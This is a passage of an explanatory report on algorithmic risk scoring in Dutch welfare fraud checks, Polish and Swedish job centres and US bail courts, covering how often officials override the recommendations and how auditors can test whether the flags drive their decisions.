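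Lighthouse could not establish whether the higher scores were wrong, because it did not have the labels that recorded who had broken the rules. It could not check, for example, whether women had violations as often as men with the same score. About half the people in the training data had a violation, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks, so the exact ratios might differ among welfare recipients generally. The tests also covered only the version from 2020 and 2021, although about 70% of its variables were the same as in the first version.

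The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to how often an investigation found a violation, about 32 of every 100 people selected by the model would have had one, compared with 21 of every 100 selected by lottery. On that reading, the model slightly reduced the number of investigations that found nothing, from 790 to about 685 per 1,000, while directing more of them at young people and those with poor Dutch.

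As in the childcare case, the consequences of an investigation depended on law and policy, which were not part of the model. Investigators could visit homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. Rotterdam pointed out that the law requires recipients to report changes in their finances and living situation, and said that finding changes early spared people larger debts.

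### Amsterdam measures its own errors

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to avoid such failures. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, follows the project from its design to its end. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a larger share of the applications with serious errors. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used only 15 inputs, leaving out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace back to the inputs.

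The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original model that show how much depends on this decision:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose application was in order | 25.86% | 43.88% |
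| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Amsterdam measured the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order, the same model was 70% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants. Yet when it flagged a Dutch applicant, the flag was more likely to be a mistake.

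The percentages are consistent with one another (for instance, 13.70 divided by 34.58 is 39.6%), but they do not describe ordinary applicants. They imply that 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the non-Dutch group had something worth investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

To correct the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others. Among those who had not, they did the opposite. Before this change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Afterwards, the rates were nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often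 a flag was mistaken.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original pattern. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate. In late November the official in charge of social affairs told the city council he was stopping the pilot. Amsterdam estimated it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

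The published accounts disagree about some dates. Amsterdam's own entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse's methodology says June to August. *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024, but the methodology and the joint investigation date the announcement to November 2023.

A more important disagreement is whether a person reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a person did, which would have allowed a direct comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so no comparison was possible. The Algorithm Register entry supports Lighthouse's account. It says the model labelled each application and an enforcement officer then checked the ones labelled for investigation.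 Because the officer started from the model's selection, these checks cannot show which applications a caseworker would have selected without the model.

The city had figures from before the pilot showing that its caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. By stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to a process it knew was biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to it was also a decision, although few people treated it as one.

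Lighthouse attributes some of the pilot's failure to the score above which the model flagged an application. This threshold was probably too low because applications worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in real life, and the city could simply have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse also found that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall conclusions.

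Amsterdam last edited its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model chooses applications for investigation better than staff do, although the pilot did not confirm this.

### Dividing the harm between model and rules

Even with complete records, there may be no single answer to how much of the harm a model caused. Imagine that the benefits office investigates 200 of its 1,000 applications and finds small errors in 60 of them. A random 200 would have contained only 20. Under a strict rule, each person with an error must repay €10,000; under a milder one, they would repay only the €500 they were not entitled to. The total repayments would be:

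| | Strict rule | Milder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects | €600,000 | €30,000 |
| Random selection | €200,000 | €10,000 |

Replacing the model with random selection would save applicants €400,000. Keeping the model and adopting the milder rule would save them €570,000. These savings add up to more than the €600,000 applicants paid, because the model and the existing rule each cost applicants more when combined with the other. If the office changed the rule first, removing the model afterwards would save only another €20,000. One could therefore put the model's contribution at €400,000 under the existing rule or €20,000 under the milder one.

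The rule matters more in this example, and something similar may well be true of the childcare scandal. But the total doesn't show who pays. Under the strict rule, a model that found no more errors than random selection would leave the total at €200,000, but could still make non-Dutch applicants pay most of it.

To fill in a table like this for a real agency, an investigator would need every version of the model the agency used, with its thresholds. The investigator could then rescore old applications without the citizenship factor, or with the weights from before a retraining. The investigator would also need logs of what led the agency to open each file, what the reviewer saw, and which rule produced the penalty. Working out what people would have owed under a milder rule is then mostly arithmetic. Estimating what would have happened without the model is harder because it requires a comparison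 group, such as a random sample of applications or a set that caseworkers screened without seeing the model's output.

Each of the three cases lacks some of this:

| Case | Model versions | Logs | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | Amnesty worked from official documents, without the model | Not among Amnesty's sources | Staff also selected people by hand, but partly by nationality |
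| Rotterdam | Journalists tested only the last version | Journalists had people's characteristics but not the results of their investigations | The city's random checks, which journalists could not pick out in the data |
| Amsterdam | Versions before and after reweighting | The city released totals for each group, not individual records | Caseworkers' earlier errors, but nothing for the pilot's applications |

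The Amsterdam records are the most useful for judging a model's errors, but the city stopped the short pilot early, so it did comparatively little harm. The childcare scandal did the most damage, but the evidence about its model is the weakest.

An agency can partly separate the model's influence from its staff's by examining its process one stage at a time. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit did this for the student grant checks, reporting separately on the students the agency started with, the risk profile, the staff's manual selection, how far staff followed the profile, and the students who later objected. Suppose that 30% of the benefits office's applicants are non-Dutch, compared with 45% of the people it flags and 60% of those it penalises. Half of the increase appears when the model selects files and half when caseworkers decide them. However, caseworkers may have been stricter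 with non-Dutch applicants because of the flags, so the increase at their stage could still be partly due to the model. To find out, the office would have to give caseworkers some of the same files with the flags removed.

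## How often do officials depart from the algorithm's recommendation?

Counting how often caseworkers override the flags is a simpler check than removing them. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers clear 6 of the 200 flagged files without an investigation and send 8 of the other 800 for one. They have departed from the algorithm in 14 of 1,000 decisions, or 1.4%. The managers might take this as proof that the model is good, or a critic as proof that the caseworkers approve whatever the software produces. Researchers have counted departures in several real systems, and in two of them they have also examined whether the departures improved decisions.

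### Rates from real use

Poland's job centres sorted jobseekers into three profiles from 2014 to 2019. Staff corrected fewer than 4% of the profiles, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). The figure comes from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which was based on interviews, documents and statistics.

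Sweden's employment service uses an algorithm to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It recommends either searching alone or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. The working paper *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. On average, they departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

The third count comes from a large city in the eastern United States, where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and found that judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of them.

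| System | Period | Decisions | Departures | Who counted | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish jobseeker profiles | 2014–2019 | Not given with the rate | Under 4% | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska | Government withdrew it in 2019 |
| Swedish programme recommendations | 2022 | 130,705 | 13.5% | Rambjer | Agency updated the algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly |
| US bail recommendations | October 2016 to March 2020 | 37,855 | 18% | Angelova and colleagues | City suspended it in the pandemic |

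The departure rate is harder to quantify for two Spanish tools. In Catalonia's prisons, staff interview inmates every six months and enter what they learn into RisCanvi, which rates the risk each inmate poses as low, medium or high. Euronews (2024) cites an audit that found it directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. Professionals make the final decision, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree with the algorithm in "the great majority" of cases, which could mean they depart from it 2% of the time or 20%.

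The Catalan Justice Department continued to defend RisCanvi after an external audit in 2023. Government sources told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's success rate was between 75% and 80%. If that rate is the share of assessments that are correct, staff who almost always agree with RisCanvi must be accepting most of its mistakes.

Spanish police use the other tool, VioGén, to assess the risk of further domestic violence. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals using both tools to disregard their own judgement. This is plausible, but a low override rate for VioGén would not be enough to confirm it, since officers might accept the assessments because they agree with them.

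Even a precise rate can mislead if it combines different kinds of recommendation. Swedish caseworkers departed from only 9% of recommendations to let someone search alone, but from 54% of recommendations to put someone on a programme. Their overall rate was low because about nine in ten recommendations were to search alone. Similarly, the American judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

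The Swedish figures are also partly inferred. The agency's records did not state what each caseworker had decided, so Rambjer often had to work it out from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. A caseworker who followed a recommendation for intensive training could therefore be counted as departing from it if the jobseeker found work before the course began.

### How Polish officials designed the profiles

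By the time Polish caseworkers saw a profile, politicians and senior officials had already made most of the important choices. The labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, when more than 2 million people were registered as unemployed. The year before, fewer than 13% of those registered had received a place on a programme such as training or subsidised work. About 90% belonged to groups with legal priority, so local staff effectively chose who got the few places. The ministry could not give orders to the job centres, which belonged to local government, but it drafted legislation and supplied their software.

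The new law created three profiles. People in profile I mostly got help finding vacancies. Those in profile II could apply for a wide range of programmes but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no right to regular programmes, and the alternatives were scarce. The law required only that the help be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider but did not specify their weights.

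The algorithm gave each answer to 24 questions between 0 and 8 points and combined the points into two totals, one for a person's "distance from the labour market" and one for their "readiness" to return to it. It multiplied these totals by fixed coefficients and compared the results with fixed boundaries, without using machine learning.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur used internal documents and interviews to find out who had made these choices. A team of ministry officials and staff from eight job centres had agreed on the questions and the first version of the points through discussion, without statistical analysis. They had a first version by January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law. One participant recalled that the team worked "a bit in the dark" because the draft law was secret.

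A statistician joined later, mainly to adjust the formula so that it would put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Neither parliament nor the public knew about this target. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed it to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect hundreds of thousands of people. The actual shares seem to have been quite different. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that only 2% of the unemployed were in profile I and 33% in profile III.

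The points also reflected the designers' opinions about the unemployed. People who had registered mainly to get health insurance scored as less employable, although the law entitled them to it. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish labour law requires written contracts. Some team members told the researchers they saw the algorithm as a way around a bad law they could not change.

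Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to move to programmers and other system designers. In Poland the ministry kept most of it, and the software let the ministry ration programmes without announcing it.

### Why caseworkers seldom changed a profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) attributes how they supervised it to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research paid too much attention to people's cognitive limits and too little to their working conditions.

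Policy discouraged overrides. Caseworkers had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's recommendation, so agreeing was less work. The ministry described the algorithm as advice, but in 2015 it praised the algorithm for making employees' decisions more alike, which could happen only if employees followed its recommendations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say electronic surveillance was another reason caseworkers were reluctant to override it.

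Organisational factors included heavy workloads, which left little time to write justifications, and managers' opposition to overrides. The EDPS also lists both obstacles.

Caseworkers also had different ideas of their professional role. According to the HIIG article, many treated the computer's result as final, while others considered it only one part of a broader diagnosis. A third group adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

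Such adjustments were possible because caseworkers had to choose from set answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. A caseworker who thought a woman belonged in profile II could change the answers until the software put her there. The records would then show agreement with the algorithm, although the caseworker had decided the outcome. The figure of under 4% therefore includes only open departures, and nobody knows how many hidden ones there were. Swedish caseworkers could also update a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, so the Swedish rate may have the same problem.

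Institutions outside the job centres ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, obtained the scoring rules after a court ruled that they were public information. Poland's ombudsman took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in the law itself which personal data job centres could use. A new government withdrew profiling in 2019.

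### Do departures improve decisions?

An override is useful only if it leads to a better decision than the algorithm's. This is hard to check because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. Angelova and colleagues relied on the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases showed roughly what would happen if all such defendants went free. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone.

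The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being lenient. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse.

On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

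The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants whose records looked similar. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

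These results depend on the judges having one legal aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. The measure of misconduct is also imperfect, since new arrests depend partly on where police patrol.

The Swedish caseworkers were supposed to help the people most likely to remain unemployed and also to increase employment overall, and these aims could conflict. Someone with very poor prospects may gain little from a coaching course that would quickly get another person into work. An algorithm that predicts only who is likely to stay unemployed cannot resolve this conflict, so caseworkers had a chance to improve on its recommendations.

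Rambjer found that caseworkers on average did worse than the algorithm on both aims. Of every 1,000 people they left to search alone, about 13 fewer found full-time work within six months than of every 1,000 the algorithm would have chosen. This suggests that caseworkers failed to help more of the people who needed it. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than chance.

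Going from no departures to the average rate also reduced the overall share of jobseekers in full-time work after six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect after 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant. Rambjer could not follow people for longer, so the study may have missed benefits from training that take more than a year to appear.

Employment rates varied widely with caseworkers' reasons for departing from the recommendation, which a simple count of overrides would not show. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they let someone search alone despite a recommendation for job-search help. Rambjer estimated an employment rate of 55.6% for jobseekers in general. Among those allowed to search alone, the rate was 23.5 percentage points higher for 1,164 people who already had some work or were about to start a job, and 6.8 points higher for 502 people whom caseworkers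 judged likely to find work, but 32 points lower for 195 people who had declined the help.

Caseworkers also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a gap that Rambjer considers too large for the difference in their job prospects. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives. This made access more equal, but departing from the recommendations lowered employment among natives and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants. Whether the caseworkers improved on the algorithm's recommendations therefore depends on how much weight policymakers give to equal access.

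### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Governments often allow a controversial algorithm on condition that a person reviews its output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. Reviewers generally cannot do what the rules expect, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. The rules still make a flawed system seem safe, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt it without fixing its problems. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they get public approval.

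The Polish case supports much of this argument. The watchdog, the ombudsman and the courts achieved more than caseworkers' overrides did. The ministry could say that caseworkers made the final decision, but they could not override a hidden target for how many people would get each profile. Even if caseworkers had corrected twice as many profiles, programmes would still have had too few places.

People may supervise algorithms badly because of their working conditions, which agencies can change. Sztandar-Sztanderska's four factors support this explanation. A job centre could, for example, ask staff for reasons when they accept a profile as well as when they change it. The EDPS similarly asks institutions to make oversight effective instead of abandoning it. But neither the Polish nor the Swedish research tested whether better conditions would improve overrides.

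Another reply is that 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone, since the best decision-makers improve on the recommendations while most would do better to follow them. In principle, a court could let only its best judges override the algorithm. But identifying them took an average of about 600 cases per judge and a record of what each released defendant did next. Few offices have such data, and many would struggle to explain why one official may use her judgement and her colleague may not.

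Reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. They can listen to an applicant, notice that the data are out of date, or correct an unequal distribution of help. Green could accept this and still insist that an agency show that its reviewers do these things. None of the replies gives a good reason to exempt agencies from that requirement.

### What 14 departures in 1,000 can mean

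The benefits office's rate of 1.4% is lower than any in the table, but two very different ways of working could produce the same logs. Caseworkers might read every file before looking at the flag and reach a different conclusion from the algorithm in 14 cases. Or they might accept whatever the screen shows unless an applicant complains or the file contains an obvious mix-up, which could also happen 14 times.

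If a faulty update made the model flag 100 people who had done nothing unusual, overrides would rise sharply in the office where caseworkers form their own view and hardly at all in the other. To detect this difference without waiting for such an update, an auditor would need an experiment to find out what caseworkers would have decided without the flags.

Caseworkers may also review a file carefully, disagree with the flag, and follow it anyway. In a study of bail judges, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges risk less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. Similarly, a caseworker who clears a flagged file that later proves fraudulent may have to explain herself, but nobody is likely to ask about an unnecessary investigation.

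The rate can also rise without caseworkers gaining any control. If managers lowered the threshold so that the model flagged 400 files, many of them plainly harmless, caseworkers who were no more independent than before might clear 120. At least 12% of decisions would then depart from the algorithm. Outside pressure can change the rate too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct hardly changed.

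The office could at least report the two kinds of departure separately, because mistakes of each kind harm different people. Its caseworkers cleared 6 of the flagged files (3%) and investigated 8 of the rest (1%). The office's ordinary records will show whether those 8 investigations found anything wrong, but to check whether the caseworkers were right to clear the 6 flagged files, somebody would have to investigate those as well.

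## How can one test what caused the official's decision?

To learn why caseworkers agreed with the algorithm in 986 of their 1,000 decisions, the benefits office's managers have to ask whether the caseworker would have decided otherwise if the recommendation had been different. They could not answer this causal question by investigating the 6 cleared files.

Researchers can test whether flags affect caseworkers' decisions across a group of files by choosing at random which ones to flag. The flagged and unflagged files should then be alike in other respects, so any large difference in how caseworkers treat them must come from the flags. Nobody can tell whether a flag changed the decision on a single file, because the caseworker sees that file either with a flag or without one.

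### Two offices with the same record

Suppose two offices each depart from the system's output in 14 of 1,000 decisions, but caseworkers in one defer to the flags while those in the other judge each file independently. An auditor gives both offices the same 1,000 closed files and marks a random 200 of them "flag."

The deferring caseworkers choose to investigate 194 of the 200 marked files (97%) and 8 of the 800 unmarked files (1%). The independent caseworkers pick the same suspicious files wherever the marks are, so they choose about 40 of the marked files and 160 of the unmarked files, or 20% of each group.

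Let *D*(1) be 1 if a caseworker would investigate a file that has a flag and 0 if not, and let *D*(0) be the same for that file without a flag. The effect of the flag is then

effect = average of *D*(1) − average of *D*(0)

This is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96, or 96 percentage points, in the deferring office and zero in the independent one.

The 96-point difference leaves little doubt, because the flag must have decided the outcome for at least 96% of the files. An average difference of zero is weaker evidence that the flag had no effect, because flags could push some files into investigation and keep an equal number out, for instance if some caseworkers trust the algorithm and others react against it. The auditor should therefore also compare results for each caseworker. An effect could also be missed by chance, since with these numbers of files an estimate of zero has a margin of error of about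 6 points either way.

The auditor uses closed files because a random flag on a live application could cost an innocent person money. But caseworkers may behave differently when nothing is at stake, and flags on plainly harmless files could reveal the test. Caseworkers who usually defer might then read closely, so the test would understate their deference. The office could reduce this problem by mixing test files into the normal queue, after telling staff that it will sometimes do so.

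Other designs answer related questions and have different ethical limits:

| Design | What it can show | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise recommendations on test files | Whether decisions follow what the recommendation says | Random advice could harm people if used on live cases |
| Withhold recommendations in some real cases | Whether seeing the recommendation changes decisions | Some people's cases go ahead without information that might have helped |
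| Use an accidental fault | Whether officials resisted wrong recommendations in real work | Nobody should cause or prolong a fault in order to study it |
| Record a judgement before showing the recommendation | Who changes their mind, and in which cases | Managers could use the records to punish staff |
| Insert known errors | Whether officials notice mistakes | Somebody must stop the errors before they affect anyone |

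### Withholding a risk score from a judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

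Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial of this tool in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. As far as they know, it is the first of its kind. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate which cases came with scores, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which was next. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in the group with scores and 705 in the slightly smaller group without them, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

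That average conceals some movement in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
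| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

Seeing the algorithm's recommendation moved the judge's decisions somewhat toward it, whether it was harsh or lenient. Agreement between the judge and the algorithm rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because the judge agreed with the algorithm almost as often without seeing its recommendation, an auditor who saw only the 75.5% agreement in ordinary court records might have overestimated how much the judge deferred to it.

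Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from the extra agreement. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation let them estimate the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the tool, though not either rate itself. Following the tool automatically would probably have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most judges in the city they studied, so an agency cannot assume that either result will apply to its own staff.

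Imai and colleagues also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the scores made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky.

The trial depends on two assumptions that an office would also have to check. First, the people being judged must not change their behaviour because the official saw a score, which is plausible if they do not know about it. Second, seeing the score in one case must not affect how the official decides another. Imai and colleagues offer evidence that the second assumption held in their data, but it could easily fail in the benefits office. Caseworkers who have seen flags for years may have learned what triggers a flag and continue to look for it when the flags are withheld. Withholding the flags would then have little effect on their decisions, even though the algorithm had shaped their judgement.

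### A fault in Allegheny County

It would be unethical to show officials wrong scores in real child-protection cases, but a software fault once did so in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool rates any child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

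For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. Among reports displaying a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. This suggests that they did not simply follow the displayed score, since they would then have treated reports with the same score alike. Their choices also seem to have been right, because the county opened a case in more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

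Workers had not ignored the tool, however. In a later, fuller version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from after it. Once the tool was in use, workers investigated 77% of the reports that qualified for the mandatory mark, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. They investigated qualifying reports at about the same rate whether the mark appeared or the fault had hidden it.

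The evidence is weaker for the opposite mistake, where the tool wrongly marked a report as mandatory. Workers seem to have investigated these reports more often than similar reports without the mark, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services for the family. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged workers from closing a report. But there were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure.

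A more general problem is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from other information about the reports. Reports with scores that were too low may have been more alarming in ways that the recalculated scores also missed, so workers might have investigated many of them whatever score they saw. The study therefore gives good evidence that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but it cannot establish how much a wrong score changed their decisions.

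The workers also had advantages that many officials lack. They heard the call, they could look up the correct records themselves, and many of them had done the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The workers' judgement also affected who was investigated. They investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%.

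### Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists have documented automation bias among pilots and medical staff, who sometimes ignored information that contradicted the system or stopped looking for it. The bias can lead to errors of omission, such as overlooking a wrongful payment because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as penalising someone because the software flagged them. In Allegheny County, workers largely avoided errors of omission but may have made some errors of commission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

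Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Each participant played a school board member choosing which of three new teachers would lose her job. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score predicting her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had, and told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

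Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The table gives the percentages who dismissed the one with the lowest score instead.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not significant.

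These results count against the idea that people defer especially to algorithms, but they provide little evidence about whether a flag influences a caseworker. Every participant saw a score, so the experiments do not show what people would have decided without one. If officials deferred heavily to both algorithms and human experts, to the same degree, this comparison would find no effect. The contrary evidence was also right next to the score, whereas a busy caseworker might have to search through a long file to find it.

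Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, they gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% against the Dutch one. This difference is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). The tendency was no stronger when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. Among the civil servants it was reversed, with 5.0% following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% against the Dutch one.

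Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, though they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced. One borderline result and one reversal are a good reason to check for selective adherence, though not strong evidence of it. An office could find a small average effect even if its caseworkers followed flags mainly against foreigners, so the auditor could vary the names on the test files as well as the flags.

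### Recording first judgements and planting errors

An office can also ask caseworkers to record a decision before they see the flag, then let them revise it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants classified images, then saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 85% of the time. They could change their answer if the recommendation differed from it.

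Unlike random flags, this design shows which individual decisions changed after the recommendation appeared. However, caseworkers who have already committed to an answer may defend it, or may read the file more carefully than usual. Either would make them seem more independent during the test than they normally are. Some researchers have proposed asking for a first judgement to reduce overreliance, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on such measures as mixed.

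*Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles data without first judgements by using a control group that received no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with a recommendation but only 10% of the people who see it do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. In Dane County, disagreement fell from 30.1% to 24.5%. The same calculation applied to these totals gives the judge an acceptance rate of a little under 20%.

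Planting errors tests more directly whether people notice when software is wrong. In one laboratory experiment from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants assessed versions of an AI system for detecting people that made no errors, missed some people, or both missed people and raised false alarms.

Planted errors can alter the trust they are supposed to measure. In the image experiment, the researchers warned participants that the AI might miss images that seemed easy to a person, because earlier studies had found that a single bad recommendation can make people overreact. The benefits office would have to keep planted errors rare and make them resemble its software's real mistakes. On live files, a second person would need to know about each error and correct it before anyone lost money. Even so, a test might make an applicant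 wait longer for a decision.

### Errors caught and errors introduced

Once an office knows which recommendations were wrong, it can measure how well people oversee the software. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a framework for studying how well people distinguish a signal, here a wrong recommendation, from everything else. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct ones that the reviewer changes.

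Suppose two caseworkers each review the same 500 test files, 100 with wrong recommendations and 400 with correct ones. Anna corrects 80 of the wrong ones and changes 20 of the correct ones. Ben corrects 20 and changes 80. Both override the software 100 times, but Anna leaves 40 mistakes in the files and Ben leaves 160, 60 more than there would be without any review.

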